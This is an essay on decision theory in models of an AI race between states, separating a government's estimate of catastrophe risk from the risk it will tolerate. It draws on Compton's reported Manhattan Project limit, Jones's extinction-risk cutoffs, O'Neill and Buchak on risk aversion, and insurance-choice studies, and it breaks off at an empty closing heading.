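# Beliefs about AI Catastrophe and Attitudes to Risk in Models of an AI Race

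## The risk a state expects and the risk it will accept

Economists and AI researchers have modelled the development of advanced AI as a race in which the winner gains a great deal and one competitor's carelessness may cause disaster for all of them. A government might enter such a race because it believes disaster is unlikely, or because it believes disaster is quite likely but accepts the risk for the sake of the prize. Outside observers would see the same behaviour either way, but anyone who hopes to persuade the government to stop needs to know which explanation is true.

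### Compton's limit

Physicists in the Manhattan Project, the American atomic bomb programme, faced a choice of this kind in 1942. Edward Teller suggested that the heat of a nuclear explosion might make nitrogen nuclei in the air fuse. Fusion releases energy, so each reaction might set off others until the whole atmosphere had burned. Robert Oppenheimer, soon to head the Los Alamos laboratory, took this concern to Arthur Compton, who ran the project's Chicago arm. *Oppenheimer, Bethe and the Doomsday Hypothesis* (Horgan, 2023) reprints an interview in which the physicist Hans Bethe described the episode.

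The novelist Pearl Buck interviewed Compton in 1959 for *The American Weekly*, a Sunday newspaper supplement. In her account, he would have stopped the project if the chance of destroying the earth had proved greater than about three in a million. The scientists calculated a slightly lower chance, and the work went on. The risk they calculated and the highest risk Compton would accept are separate quantities, although they happen to be close in her account.

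The figure can be traced back only to Buck's article, published fourteen years after the first bomb test, and no one has found the calculation behind it. For *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes*, Kent (2003) reviewed the analysis that Teller and two colleagues wrote up in 1946 and found convincing physical arguments against ignition, but nothing from which anyone could derive a probability. When Kent asked Bethe about the figure through an intermediary in 2000, Bethe suggested that Compton had made it up "off the top of his head", and thought it far too large. Bethe had also told Horgan that Compton never saw the calculations. An early estimate is still conceivable, because the historian Alex Wellerstein, on his Nuclear Secrecy Blog, mentions an unpublished 1943 report that he knows only by reference. Later writers have also misquoted the number. Horgan gives it as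 "one in three million", a risk nine times smaller.

It is uncertain whether Compton even named such a limit. Kent thinks he did, because Compton had every reason to correct a story that had him gambling with the human race and, as far as Kent knows, never tried. Horgan's *Bethe, Teller, Trinity and the End of Earth* reports Bethe's view that Buck had "completely misunderstood" Compton. Nautilus' *The Day Oppenheimer Feared He Might Blow Up the World* notes that many of the quotations in Buck's article repeat Compton's 1956 memoir almost word for word, which leaves some doubt about how much of the interview took place. Compton's silence is weak evidence against that doubt. The three in a million is best taken as a second-hand report of what one man would tolerate, not as evidence of what the physicists had calculated.

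The memoir suggests a much stricter attitude. In the passage quoted in *Competitive development of dangerous technologies* (Polborn, 2025), Compton writes that enslavement by the Nazis would be preferable to taking a chance on "drawing the final curtain on mankind". He names no acceptable chance there, and someone who meant those words literally would have stopped the project even if the chance of catastrophe were one in a billion. Buck's article contains nearly the same sentence, so it attributes to Compton both an absolute refusal and a numerical limit. Polborn, an economist, supposes that Compton came to accept a trade-off after he had time to think. That may be true, but the only evidence for it is the same doubtful figure.

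### A race with a shared catastrophe

Polborn begins with the bomb because he sees the same structure in artificial intelligence. Suppose two rival states are racing to build AI systems far more capable than people. The winner can expect faster growth and perhaps a decisive military lead. But either state could lose control of its systems, so that neither developers nor governments can direct or stop them. A burning atmosphere would have killed Germans and Americans alike, whoever had built the bomb. Likewise, in models of an AI race, a loss of control is a catastrophe for every state, including those that did not cause it. Polborn also lets the catastrophe stand for disasters short of extinction, such as a collapse of employment so sudden that all the competitors end up worse off.

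Each state can race, which means developing advanced AI at full speed, or hold back, which means accepting some restraint. One form of restraint is the pause proposed in a 2023 open letter, under which all AI laboratories would stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading model, for at least six months. In the models, a state is a single decision-maker with one set of beliefs and preferences. Real governments contain many people who disagree, so this simplification matters when inferring a government's beliefs from its conduct.

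The physicist Max Tegmark and three of his students have urged AI companies to calculate a "Compton constant", which a Guardian report, *AI firms warned to calculate threat of super intelligence*, describes as the probability that an all-powerful AI escapes human control. This is a measure of expected risk, and a government that trusted it would still have to decide how much risk to accept.

### Probability as degree of belief

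The catastrophe probability, *p*, is a degree of belief. It measures how strongly a given state, with the evidence it has, expects catastrophe if it races. Bethe resisted describing ignition of the atmosphere in these terms. "Ignition is not a matter of probabilities; it is simply impossible," he wrote, according to Nautilus. He was right about the physics. In *LLL Comments on the Ultimate Catastrophe*, Batzel (1975) reported new computer calculations from the Livermore weapons laboratory. Even assuming a 375-megaton explosion and fusion rates well above the measured ones, the reactions in the air died out after adding less than 2.5 percent to the energy of the blast.

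But Compton in 1942 had neither those calculations nor Bethe's command of the subject. The nitrogen in the air would either burn or not, and only his confidence about it was a matter of degree. Two people can therefore hold different values of *p* for the same bomb without either making a logical mistake, because they have seen different evidence or trust the same evidence to different extents.

Any one simulation of the explosion predicts either ignition or no ignition, so Polborn attributes the uncertainty to the chance that the physicists picked a wrong simulation. Bomb designers did sometimes make such mistakes. An early hydrogen bomb released 250 percent of the yield they had calculated, because they had assumed that the lithium-7 in its fuel was nearly inert. Given such errors, Polborn suggests that a realistic belief in ignition might have been 1 percent, more than three thousand times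 Buck's figure. That looks high. In a comment that Horgan prints, Wellerstein explains that in the 1946 analysis, energy losses exceeded energy production by a factor of about 1.6 even at the most dangerous temperature, and that no weapon then under consideration could come near that temperature. The three physicists still ended their paper by calling for more work, because the argument was complex and good experimental data were lacking.

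### Utility and expected utility

Whether a risk is acceptable depends on what is at stake as well as how probable it is. Kent illustrates this with a later scare, in which some people feared that a particle collider at Brookhaven in New York State might produce an exotic form of matter that would consume the Earth. Dar and colleagues, a group of physicists, put the chance of this over ten years of operation at less than two in a hundred million, and called that bound "safe and stringent". Kent had doubts about the assumptions behind the bound, but his main objection applies even if the bound is correct. With a world population of six billion, it allows for up to 120 expected deaths, and he was confident that no government would have authorised a physics experiment that was certain to kill 120 people.

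Here both sides used the same figure for the risk and disagreed about whether it was small enough. Kent's own answer depended heavily on whether he counted future generations. He argued that consistency with British rules on radiation hazards required a risk of catastrophe far below one in 10<sup>15</sup> per year. When he included the people who would never be born, the figure became one in 10<sup>22</sup>.

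Decision theorists represent such judgements as utilities, which are numbers assigned to outcomes, with higher numbers for outcomes the decision-maker prefers. An option's expected utility is the sum of the utilities of its possible outcomes, each multiplied by that outcome's probability. In the standard theory, a rational agent picks the option with the highest expected utility. Counting deaths is one crude way to assign utilities, because a state may also care about its independence, wealth or rank among other states.

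### The basic decision

Strip the AI race down to one state's choice, and three outcomes remain:

- *W*, a safe win: the state races, no catastrophe follows, and it gains the prize.
- *S*, restraint: the state holds back and lives with the result.
- *C*, catastrophe: the state races and catastrophe follows.

Write *u*(*W*), *u*(*S*) and *u*(*C*) for their utilities, and suppose that the state ranks them in that order, with the safe win best and catastrophe worst. Holding back gives *u*(*S*) for certain. Racing gives *C* with probability *p* and *W* with probability 1 − *p*. So the state races when

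$$(1-p)\,u(W) + p\,u(C) > u(S).$$

Collecting the terms in *p* on one side turns this into

$$p < p^* = \frac{u(W)-u(S)}{u(W)-u(C)}.$$

The state's tolerance threshold, *p*\*, is the highest probability of catastrophe at which it would still race, though at exactly *p*\* it is indifferent. The numerator is what the state gains by winning safely rather than holding back, and the denominator is how much worse catastrophe is than a safe win. A bigger prize raises the threshold, while a worse catastrophe or a more comfortable life under restraint lowers it.

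Utilities have no natural zero and no natural unit, much like temperatures. Adding a constant to all three, or multiplying all three by the same positive number, leaves *p*\* where it was. One may therefore set *u*(*W*) = 1 and *u*(*C*) = 0, and the rule becomes

$$p^* = 1 - u(S).$$

If *u*(*S*) is 0.9 on this scale, the state is indifferent between restraint for certain and a gamble with a 90 percent chance of a safe win and a 10 percent chance of catastrophe. The number combines how bad the state thinks catastrophe would be with how it feels about gambling itself, and "risk aversion" can refer to either of these, among other things.

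A state with *u*(*S*) = 0.9 has a threshold of 0.1. If it puts the chance of catastrophe at 5 percent, racing has an expected utility of 0.95, which is higher than 0.9, so it races. If new research convinces it that the chance is 20 percent, the expected utility of racing falls to 0.8 and it holds back, although its preferences haven't changed. A neighbour that shares the first state's original estimate of 5 percent but is more content with restraint, with *u*(*S*) = 0.97, has a threshold of 0.03 and holds back.

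Compton's reported limit of three in a million looks strange on this scale, because it means *u*(*S*) = 0.999997. If the alternative was Nazi rule, as his memoir assumes, then he thought the step from Nazi rule to the end of mankind was about 333,000 times as large as the step from victory to Nazi rule. His real alternative was somewhat better than that, since stopping the project would not have made a German victory certain. The memoir's absolute refusal is even harder to fit in. It requires *p*\* = 0, which the formula gives only if victory is no better than Nazi rule or the end of mankind is infinitely bad. Polborn represents such a person with a prize of zero. In his model, catastrophe has utility −1 and surviving without the prize has utility 0. If restraint takes the place of that middle outcome, a prize worth *π* gives a threshold of *π*/(1 + *π*), so a prize as good as catastrophe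 is bad would justify racing at up to even odds of catastrophe.

### Belief or tolerance

Whether two states act differently or alike, the reason may lie in *p*, in *p*\*, or in both. Bethe and Compton both continued work on the bomb, but that fact alone doesn't show how their reasons differed. Bethe thought ignition was impossible, so his willingness to continue reveals almost nothing about how much risk he would have accepted. Compton, if Buck reported him correctly, continued with a risk just below his limit, and a slightly higher estimate would have stopped him.

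Cases of restraint can also mislead. Albert Speer, Hitler's armaments minister, recalled that Werner Heisenberg, who led the German physicists, would not promise him that a chain reaction could be kept under control, and that Hitler disliked the idea of ruling a burning planet. Polborn believes this fear contributed to Germany's decision against a bomb programme. Nautilus instead attributes the decision to the German scientists' doubt that they could finish a bomb in time to affect the war. If so, Germany's restraint is weak evidence of either the risk it expected or the risk it would have accepted.

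The basic decision also leaves out the rival's choice. It treats restraint as a fixed outcome with a known value, but Compton's alternative to building the bomb looked so bad because Germany might build it if America did not. It also omits the cases where a state races and loses, or holds back and then suffers a catastrophe caused by its rival. Published models of an AI race add these possibilities, so *u*(*S*) depends on what a state expects its rival to do.

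## What it means for a state to be averse to risk

A state with a low tolerance threshold is not necessarily risk-averse. The threshold can be low for at least four reasons, and only one of them is a dislike of risk itself.

A state that values a safe win at 100, restraint at 90 and catastrophe at 0 has a threshold of 10 percent by the formula for *p*\*. Each of the changes below roughly halves that threshold.

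| Change | *u*(*W*) | *u*(*S*) | *u*(*C*) | *p*\* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100 | 90 | 0 | 10% |
| Further gains matter less | 95 | 90 | 0 | 5.3% |
| Catastrophe is more severe | 100 | 90 | −100 | 5% |
| Restraint is more attractive | 100 | 95 | 0 | 5% |
| The state dislikes gambles as such | 100 | 90 | 0 | 5.1% |

Further gains may matter less to a state that is already rich and secure. Catastrophe is worse for a state that counts future generations, as Kent did. Restraint is more attractive to a state that trusts its rival to hold back too, or that would not much mind the rival's victory. The last row uses the starting utilities, but the state squares its probability of success before weighing the outcomes, a rule from the philosopher Lara Buchak.

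Rescaling the values to run from 0 to 1 makes the middle three rows hard to tell apart, because the only change in each is that restraint has a value of about 0.95 instead of 0.9. The reasons for the higher value still matter in practice, because a treaty can make restraint more comfortable but can't change how bad extinction would be.

### The missing scale

Economists usually define risk aversion by comparing a gamble with its average payoff. Given a choice between $100 for certain and an even chance of $0 or $200, a risk-neutral person is indifferent, while a risk-averse person prefers the certain $100. In expected utility theory, a risk-averse person has a concave utility function for money, which means each extra dollar adds less utility than the one before.

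This definition requires an amount that can be averaged, and O'Neill (1998) argues in *Risk Aversion in International Relations Theory* that most decisions by states lack one. Concavity is defined by comparing equal increases in the thing the decision-maker wants, so it requires an interval scale, on which equal differences between numbers correspond to equal differences in the world. Money qualifies, because the same dollar bill turns $2 into $3 and $5 into $6. Unemployment also qualifies, but IQ does not, because it is unclear in what sense a rise from 60 to 70 equals a rise from 130 to 140. A state deciding whether to fight a war or sign a treaty has several aims at once, and nobody can mark off equal steps from defeat to peace to victory. O'Neill concludes that calling such a state risk-averse in the economists' sense is meaningless, even if its utilities could be measured precisely.

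Even when outcomes can be measured on a scale, switching to a different scale can change whether someone seems to seek or avoid risk. O'Neill imagines an investor who puts away $10,000 for ten years at an uncertain annual interest rate *i*, and whose utility is *i*<sup>3/2</sup>. The investor seems to seek risk because this utility is convex in the interest rate, but also seems to avoid risk because it is concave in final wealth (though only for rates above about 6 percent, a qualification O'Neill omits). If the rate is equally likely to be 10 or 20 percent, the investor prefers this gamble to a certain 15 percent, the average rate, but would rather have the gamble's average final wealth, about $43,900, for certain. These preferences are consistent because a certain 15 percent would yield only about $40,500.

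Some theorists of war have created a scale for outcomes by spacing them equally. In one early theory that O'Neill criticises, a leader is risk-averse if the utility of the status quo lies above the midpoint between defeat and victory. Under this rule, every state in an AI race with a threshold below 50 percent would be risk-averse, which probably includes any government that takes catastrophe to mean extinction. The classification also depends on how the analyst lists the outcomes. If the analyst splits defeat into three outcomes (losing badly, losing and losing indecisively), the middle of the list shifts, and a leader whose preferences have not changed may go from risk-averse to risk-seeking.

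### Two definitions that need no scale

O'Neill's first alternative compares two decision-makers, A and B, directly, using A's utilities in place of a neutral scale. Each outcome for A is paired with an outcome for B, and each pair is plotted as a point, with A's utility on the horizontal axis and B's on the vertical. If the points form a rising concave curve, B is more risk-averse than A.

In the basic decision, the curve has only three points. If restraint is worth 0.9 to one state and 0.97 to its neighbour, they are (0, 0), (0.9, 0.97) and (1, 1). The middle point lies above the straight line between the other two, so the neighbour is more risk-averse. O'Neill also expresses the comparison as a critical probability, the lowest chance of winning at which someone would take the gamble. In the basic decision this is 1 − *p*\*, or 90 percent for the first state and 97 percent for its neighbour.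 So "more risk-averse" can still mean that a state demands better odds before it will race, without implying any particular reason for the demand.

Psychologists have measured people's critical probabilities with questions such as what chance of success a young woman should require before she gives up medicine for music. O'Neill reports that the answers correlate with traits such as impulsiveness, and that people respond fairly consistently to one type of danger but differently across physical, emotional and financial dangers. The subjects were students and business executives, and their answers are a weak basis for predicting that a government cautious about trade will be cautious about AI.

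With a fourth outcome, two states may differ in their attitudes to risk without either being more risk-averse overall. Suppose that on the same 0-to-1 scale, state A puts its rival's safe win at 0.5 and restraint at 0.9, while state B puts them at 0.6 and 0.85. If the alternative to racing is the rival's victory, A will accept up to a 50 percent chance of catastrophe and B up to 40 percent. If the alternative is restraint, A will accept up to 10 percent and B up to 15 percent.

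O'Neill's second alternative restores a neutral standard for decisions that involve several goods. Suppose you must choose between an even chance of getting both a car and a boat or neither, and an even chance of getting only the car or only the boat. Either way you have a 50 percent chance of the car and a 50 percent chance of the boat, so it doesn't matter which you like better. A risk-averse person wants to be sure of getting something. For someone who maximises expected utility, that means

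$$u(\text{neither}) + u(\text{both}) < u(\text{car}) + u(\text{boat}).$$

Mathematicians call this property submodularity. Suppose a state values a lead in military AI at 6, a lead in commercial AI at 6, both at 10 and neither at 0. An even chance of both leads or neither is then worth 5, while an even chance of one lead or the other is worth 6, so the state is risk-averse. If the two leads reinforced each other and were worth 15 together, the all-or-nothing gamble would be worth 7.5 and the state would be risk-seeking. The definition requires only that having a lead counts as more than lacking it, and doesn't need an interval scale.

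It works badly for the basic decision, where the two goods would be survival and the prize, because the prize is worthless without survival. The sum for having both goods and having neither is *u*(*W*) + *u*(*C*), while the sum for having one good at a time is *u*(*S*) + *u*(*C*), which is always smaller. Every state would therefore count as risk-seeking, however cautious it was. O'Neill notes a similar problem with left and right shoes and leaves analysts to avoid such cases at their discretion. Only the comparison of critical probabilities is useful for the basic decision.

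### Jones's tolerable risk

Consumption has an interval scale, so economists can keep the standard definition of risk aversion if they treat the benefit of AI as higher living standards. In *The A.I. Dilemma* (working paper 2023, journal article 2024), Jones uses this definition to ask how much extinction risk faster growth would justify.

In his first model, a planner chooses how long to run an advanced AI. Each year of use raises consumption by about 10 percent and carries a 1 percent risk of human extinction, a figure that Jones admits is made up. If humanity survives, people enjoy the higher consumption for ever. The planner stops when another year of growth is no longer worth the added risk, which happens when

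$$v(c) = \frac{g}{\delta}.$$

Here *g* is the growth rate, *δ* is the yearly risk, and *v*(*c*) is the value of a year of life divided by a year's consumption. Jones values a year of life in the United States at about $250,000 and puts average yearly consumption at about $40,000, so *v* starts near 6. If *g*/*δ* is 10, the planner runs the AI until *v* reaches 10.

How long that takes depends on the coefficient of relative risk aversion, *γ*, which measures how quickly extra consumption loses its value. When consumption doubles, the value of one more dollar falls to a half if *γ* is 1 (logarithmic utility), to a quarter if *γ* is 2 and to an eighth if *γ* is 3. With logarithmic utility, *v* rises so slowly that consumption must grow 55-fold, so the planner runs the AI for 40 years and accepts a 33 percent chance of extinction. With *γ* = 2, consumption needs to rise by only 57 percent, which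 takes 4.5 years and carries a 4 percent risk. With *γ* = 3, the planner stops after 2.4 years, at a risk of 2 percent.

The answer is just as sensitive to the yearly risk, even with logarithmic utility. The planner accepts a one-in-three chance of extinction when the risk is 1 percent a year. Doubling the risk to 2 percent lowers *g*/*δ* to 5, which is less than today's value of life, so the planner never turns the AI on.

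Jones's second model is closer to the basic decision. The planner faces a single risk of extinction if it adopts AI, and Jones calculates the highest risk worth taking. He sets the utility of death at zero, so this cutoff is one minus the ratio of welfare without AI to welfare with it, which is *p*\* = 1 − *u*(*S*) in different notation. Without AI, consumption grows by 2 percent a year and 1 percent of people die each year. The table gives the cutoffs for four versions of success.

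| *γ* | 10% growth | 10% growth, death rate halved | Infinite consumption | Infinite consumption, death rate halved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 35% | 57.2% | 93.4% | 95.1% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 29.0% | 7.1% | 30.4% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 26.5% | 2.6% | 26.9% |

When *γ* is above 1, utility has a ceiling, so even infinite consumption is not much better than rapid growth. Longer lives do far more to justify the gamble, because years gained and years lost to extinction are measured in the same units. The exact cutoffs are less certain than this pattern. In slides for an August 2025 talk, Jones summarised the result for *γ* of 2 or 3 as "2% or less", lower than the 4.9 percent in the working paper.

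In Jones's model, risk aversion means that each further gain in consumption is worth less than the last. He keeps today's value of life at 6 for every *γ*, so a planner with *γ* = 3 fears death no more than one with logarithmic utility, but values getting richer less. The model also treats a 10 percent chance that everyone dies as equivalent to the certain death of 10 percent of the population. Jones acknowledges that many people consider extinction worse, which would lower the cutoffs. Because *γ* describes only preferences about consumption, a government that wants AI mainly to stay ahead of its rival might still want it badly even if it had plenty of consumer goods.

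Jones's planner has no rival, so refusing AI means continuing with 2 percent growth. A state in a race that refuses AI may instead be left with its rival's victory or a catastrophe that its rival causes. Either would make restraint less valuable, so Jones's cutoffs may understate the risk that a competing state would accept.

Jones's later work has not added the rival. In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, Jones (2025) takes the development of AI for granted and asks how much a single representative agent, with a coefficient of 2, should spend on making it safer. In his baseline, which starts from a 1 percent risk, the agent should spend 15.8 percent of GDP a year for ten years. His August 2025 slides leave competition and race dynamics as an open question. In his February 2026 slides, *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, he observes that AI laboratories do not bear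 the full cost of the risks they create, but he does not model the race between them. Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026) include rival firms in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*. Above a critical market size, firms in their model race to build artificial general intelligence even though achieving it has negative expected value.

### Disliking the gamble itself

Expected utility theory represents all of a decision-maker's caution in the utilities. O'Neill describes an examination question based on this. A risk-averse person can choose between a sure outcome with a utility of 100 and an even gamble with an expected utility of 100. The person is indifferent, because the utilities already reflect their attitude to risk, but students tend to answer that the person will take the sure outcome.

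Some common preferences are inconsistent with maximising expected utility. In an example from the economist Maurice Allais, many people prefer $1 million for certain to a gamble with a 10 percent chance of $5 million, an 89 percent chance of $1 million and a 1 percent chance of nothing. Yet they also prefer a 10 percent chance of $5 million to an 11 percent chance of $1 million. No assignment of utilities to the sums of money makes both choices maximise expected utility.

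A theorem by the economist Matthew Rabin supports the same conclusion. Someone who maximises expected utility and would refuse, whatever their wealth, an even chance of losing $100 or gaining $110 must also refuse an even chance of losing $1,000 or gaining any sum. Armendt (2013), in *On Risk and Rationality*, takes the theorem as strong evidence that concave utility cannot fully explain plausible levels of risk aversion, but also thinks it is less of a problem for one person's preferences at a single moment than it first appears.

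In the early 1980s the economist John Quiggin proposed rank-dependent utility, in which an outcome's weight depends on both its probability and its rank among the possible outcomes. Buchak's risk-weighted expected utility has a similar structure. Briggs (2015) explains in a review of *Risk and Rationality* that Buchak presents it as a rival account of ideal rationality, not as a description of how people choose.

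To value a gamble between two outcomes, start with the worse one, which the decision-maker will get at the least. Then add the improvement offered by the better outcome, weighted by a function *r* of its probability. In the basic decision, racing is worth

$$u(C) + r(1-p)\,[u(W)-u(C)].$$

If *r* leaves probabilities unchanged, the result is ordinary expected utility. If *r* squares them, the decision-maker gives an uncertain success less weight than its probability.

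Suppose a safe win is worth 1, catastrophe 0 and restraint 0.70, and the probability *p* that racing ends in catastrophe is 20 percent. An expected-utility maximiser values racing at 0.80, so it races. A state that squares the probability of success values racing at 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64, so it chooses restraint. The first state stops racing when *p* exceeds 30 percent and the second when *p* exceeds about 16 percent, although both assign the same utility to every outcome.

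The cautious state still believes that catastrophe has a 20 percent chance, not a 36 percent chance, despite the figure of 0.64. Some applications of prospect theory, a psychological account of choice, treat a distorted probability weight as a mistake about the odds. For Buchak, the weights express how much a decision-maker cares about the better and worse prospects, and involve no mistake about the facts.

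Risk aversion also differs from the dislike of unknown probabilities, which economists call ambiguity aversion. O'Neill points out that someone may avoid gambles with unknown odds and still enjoy gambles with known ones, and he cites experiments that found no correlation between the two attitudes. The two are easy to confuse with AI because nobody knows the odds. A government that is reluctant to race may dislike not knowing the odds more than it dislikes the risk itself.

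### Is it rational to weight risks this way?

The main objection is that such weighting is irrational. The philosopher Richard Pettigrew argues in M-Phi's *Buchak on risk and rationality III* (2014) that anyone who departs from expected utility has preferences that conflict with their own estimates of what the options are worth. The cautious state's best estimate of the utility of racing is 0.80, yet it chooses restraint, which it knows is worth 0.70.

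Pettigrew also argues that expected utility theory can accommodate the same preferences if one redescribes the outcomes. For example, the state might value not having gambled with everyone's lives, which would make restraint worth about 0.84 instead of 0.70. An expected-utility maximiser with that value for restraint would also have a threshold of about 16 percent.

In *Revisiting Risk and Rationality*, Buchak rejects both arguments. She maintains that people who weight risks as her theory describes are rational and that expected utility theory cannot capture their preferences. On her view, a rational agent may care about the spread of possible outcomes, including how bad the worst one is, as well as their average. This reply looks strong for an AI race. A gambler who plays many rounds can expect to end up near the average, but a state that risks extinction gets only one outcome and has no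 later rounds in which to recover.

She grants in *Revisiting Risk and Rationality* that the criticisms reveal some drawbacks of her theory. A general difficulty for such theories arises when choices come in sequence. Suppose there is an even chance that a breakthrough in AI safety will soon give the cautious state a safe win whatever it has planned. If the breakthrough fails, the state must choose between racing, at a 20 percent risk, and holding back. In advance, a plan to race has a 90 percent chance of a safe win and is worth 0.81. A plan to hold back guarantees at least 0.70 and adds an even chance of 0.30 more, so it is worth 0.70 + 0.25 × 0.30 = 0.775. The state therefore plans to race. But if the breakthrough fails, racing is worth 0.64 and holding back 0.70, so the state abandons its plan, even though it had allowed for this possibility from the start. Such reversals are awkward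 for a government that wants other states to rely on its announcements. An expected-utility maximiser would plan to race and then do so.

Philosophers also disagree about whether the theory can explain the Allais choices that helped to motivate it. Thoma and Weisberg (2019), in *No escape from Allais*, argue that the theory properly applies only in a "grand world" setting, where the description of an outcome includes everything the agent cares about. A prize of $1 million is not a final outcome in this sense, since much about the winner's life remains uncertain. They argue that the theory has trouble explaining the Allais choices in this setting.

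Restraint in an AI race is also a gamble, because the rival may still cause a catastrophe. Suppose that holding back leaves a 10 percent chance of this and otherwise yields a result worth 0.78. The expected utility of restraint is then about 0.70, so the expected-utility maximiser still races. But the cautious state now values restraint at 0.81 × 0.78, or about 0.63, slightly less than the 0.64 it assigns to racing. It therefore races too, although its attitude to risk has not changed.

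## Why one choice fits many combinations of belief and attitude

A state's decision to race doesn't by itself reveal how likely it thinks catastrophe is, or how much risk it would accept. The argument for this has three premises:

1. A state races when its catastrophe probability *p* is below its tolerance threshold *p*\*, and holds back when *p* is above it.
2. An observer sees the choice but neither of the two numbers.
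3. Either number could be different while the other stayed the same.

A decision to race therefore shows only that *p* is below *p*\*. Every pair of numbers that meets this condition explains the decision equally well.

The third premise matters because a known link between the numbers would let an observer learn more from a state's choice. If every state had a threshold of 10 percent, any state that raced would have to believe the risk was below 10 percent. But a government's belief about how easily AI systems escape control doesn't determine how much it values its independence or how bad it would find life under restraint.

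On a square graph with *p* along the bottom and *p*\* up the side, both running from 0 to 100 percent, states that race lie above the diagonal and states that hold back lie below it. Seeing a state race therefore rules out only half the square. The remaining half includes both a state that thinks catastrophe is impossible and a state that thinks it 90 percent likely but would accept a 95 percent chance.

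Economists call two explanations observationally equivalent if they predict the same observed choices. Identification means working out from data which of several explanations is true.

### States A and B

The table shows four states, with a safe win worth 1 and catastrophe worth 0 to each of them.

| State | *p* | Value of restraint | *p*\* | Value of racing | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2% | 0.95 | 5% | 0.98 | Race |
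| B | 20% | 0.40 | 60% | 0.80 | Race |
| D | 20% | 0.95 | 5% | 0.80 | Hold back |
| E | 2% | 0.99 | 1% | 0.98 | Hold back |

State A would stop racing if it thought the risk of catastrophe was above 5 percent, but it puts the risk at only 2 percent, so it races. State B puts the risk at 20 percent and races anyway because restraint is worth so little to it. B does not have to enjoy taking risks to make this choice. It may simply expect restraint to leave it at the mercy of a hostile rival.

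State D has B's belief and A's preferences, and it holds back. State E agrees with A about the risk but also holds back, because it is so content with restraint that it would accept only a 1 percent chance of catastrophe. An observer who assumed that only sceptics race and only alarmed states hold back would be right about the beliefs of A and D but wrong about those of B and E.

Such a mistake would become obvious when the evidence changed. If a new study convinced both A and B that the risk is 10 percent, A would stop because its estimate had risen fivefold, while B, whose estimate had halved, would have even less reason to stop.

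Independent information about one number would narrow the range for the other. If a leaked document showed that B's government put the risk at 20 percent, its decision to race would imply a threshold above 20 percent, and so a value for restraint below 0.80. The observer still couldn't tell whether that value was 0.79 or 0.10.

### Different beliefs, identical behaviour

States A and B would choose differently in other situations. If restraint became worth 0.90 to both, A would still race, because racing is worth 0.98 to it, but B would hold back. An observer who could measure their utilities and vary the value of restraint could therefore tell them apart.

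That method fails if the observer doesn't know how a state treats probabilities. Buchak's theory allows the cautious state to square its probability of success, so it values racing at 0.64 when it believes the risk is 20 percent. A state that maximises expected utility gives racing the same value if it believes the risk is 36 percent. If restraint gives both states the same guaranteed value, they make the same choice, whatever that value is.

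Every belief has a counterpart of this kind. A state that believes *p* and squares the probability of success behaves like an expected-utility maximiser who believes

$$1-(1-p)^2 = 2p-p^2.$$

So a belief of 5 percent looks like one of 9.75 percent, and a belief of 50 percent looks like one of 75 percent. If the two governments published honest forecasts, they would disagree about the danger of AI but follow the same policy.

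### What insurance choices can and cannot separate

Economists face this problem when they study insurance, where they have far better data. Barseghyan, Molinari and colleagues point out in *Estimating Risk Preferences in the Field* that, even in expected utility theory, people's attitudes to risk can differ either because extra wealth loses its value faster for some than for others or because they hold different beliefs. A household that pays more for better cover may hate losing money, or it may expect an accident.

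The same four economists analysed such choices in detail in *The Nature of Risk Preferences* (Barseghyan, Molinari and colleagues, 2013). They obtained a large American insurer's records for more than 400,000 households and concentrated on 4,170 that had first bought car and home insurance from the company in the same year, either 2005 or 2006. Each household had chosen three deductibles, one for car collisions, one for other damage to the car and one for the home. A deductible is the part of a loss that the household pays itself, and a lower deductible means a higher premium. The records also listed the options each household had turned down and their prices.

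The researchers estimated each household's chance of making a claim from its characteristics and claims history. They used more than 1.2 million household-years of records each for car and home insurance. The average yearly chance of a claim was 6.9 percent for collisions, 2.1 percent for other car damage and 8.4 percent for home insurance.

A household with a 5 percent chance of a claim might pay up to $50 extra to cut its insurance deductible from $1,000 to $500. It may be indifferent to risk but act as if the chance of a claim were 10 percent, since 10 percent of $500 is $50. Or it may use the correct 5 percent and be strongly averse to losing money. It takes a second price to tell these explanations apart. To cut the deductible again, from $500 to $250, the household would pay up to $25 if it acts on 10 percent, but only $18.61 if it uses 5 percent and is averse to losing money.

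The researchers compared choices from menus with several deductibles and found that both explanations played a part, but that the treatment of probabilities usually mattered more. Households acted as if a 2 percent chance of a claim were 8 percent, a 5 percent chance were 11 percent and a 10 percent chance were 16 percent. At a 5 percent chance, a risk-neutral household would pay $25 to halve a $1,000 deductible. Adding the estimated aversion to losing money raises this to about $35, adding only the distortion of probabilities to about $56, and adding both to about $75.

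According to two psychological theories, people overinsure because they feel losses or disappointments especially keenly. Both theories imply that the distortion should vanish as a claim becomes very unlikely. It did not vanish in the results, so neither theory can be the whole explanation.

Yet the researchers could not tell whether the distortion came from mistaken beliefs. A household that acts as if a 5 percent chance were 11 percent may know the true figure and give it extra weight, or it may believe that the chance is 11 percent. Barseghyan and colleagues note that the distinction does not affect predictions of which deductible people will choose. It matters for policy, though, because teaching households the true odds would help those who are mistaken and might do nothing for those who give small risks extra weight. Likewise, someone who wants to change a state's decision about whether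 to race needs to know the reasons for it, even though someone who wants only to predict the decision may not.

In a companion paper, *Distinguishing Probability Weighting from Risk Misperceptions in Field Data*, Barseghyan, Molinari and colleagues (2013) show that an observer can't tell probability weighting from mistaken belief when a single loss either happens or doesn't. To tell them apart, the observer needs choices with at least three outcomes, and the order of those outcomes from worst to best must change from one option to another.

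Suppose a household faces two possible losses, each with a 9.1 percent chance, and never suffers both. If it overestimates the odds, it assigns both losses the same inflated probability, whatever deductibles it chooses. If it instead weights outcomes by rank, it gives the larger loss more weight. Under the weighting function in the simulation, it treats the larger loss as having a 14.7 percent chance and the smaller one a 4.2 percent chance. This gives the household a reason to keep the two losses equal, so it tends to choose equal deductibles.

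The researchers simulated 5,000 households with mistaken beliefs and 5,000 that weighted outcomes by rank. The correlation between the two deductibles was 0.05 in the first group and 0.70 in the second. When they fitted the model of mistaken belief as closely as possible to the second group's choices, it still produced a correlation of only 0.03. The test therefore works on artificial data, though they did not apply it to real households in that paper.

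This test works poorly for an AI race because catastrophe is the worst outcome of every option, so its rank never changes. Governments also don't choose from a list of options with stated prices, and no one has enough records to calculate the true chance of losing control.

### Would more choices settle it?

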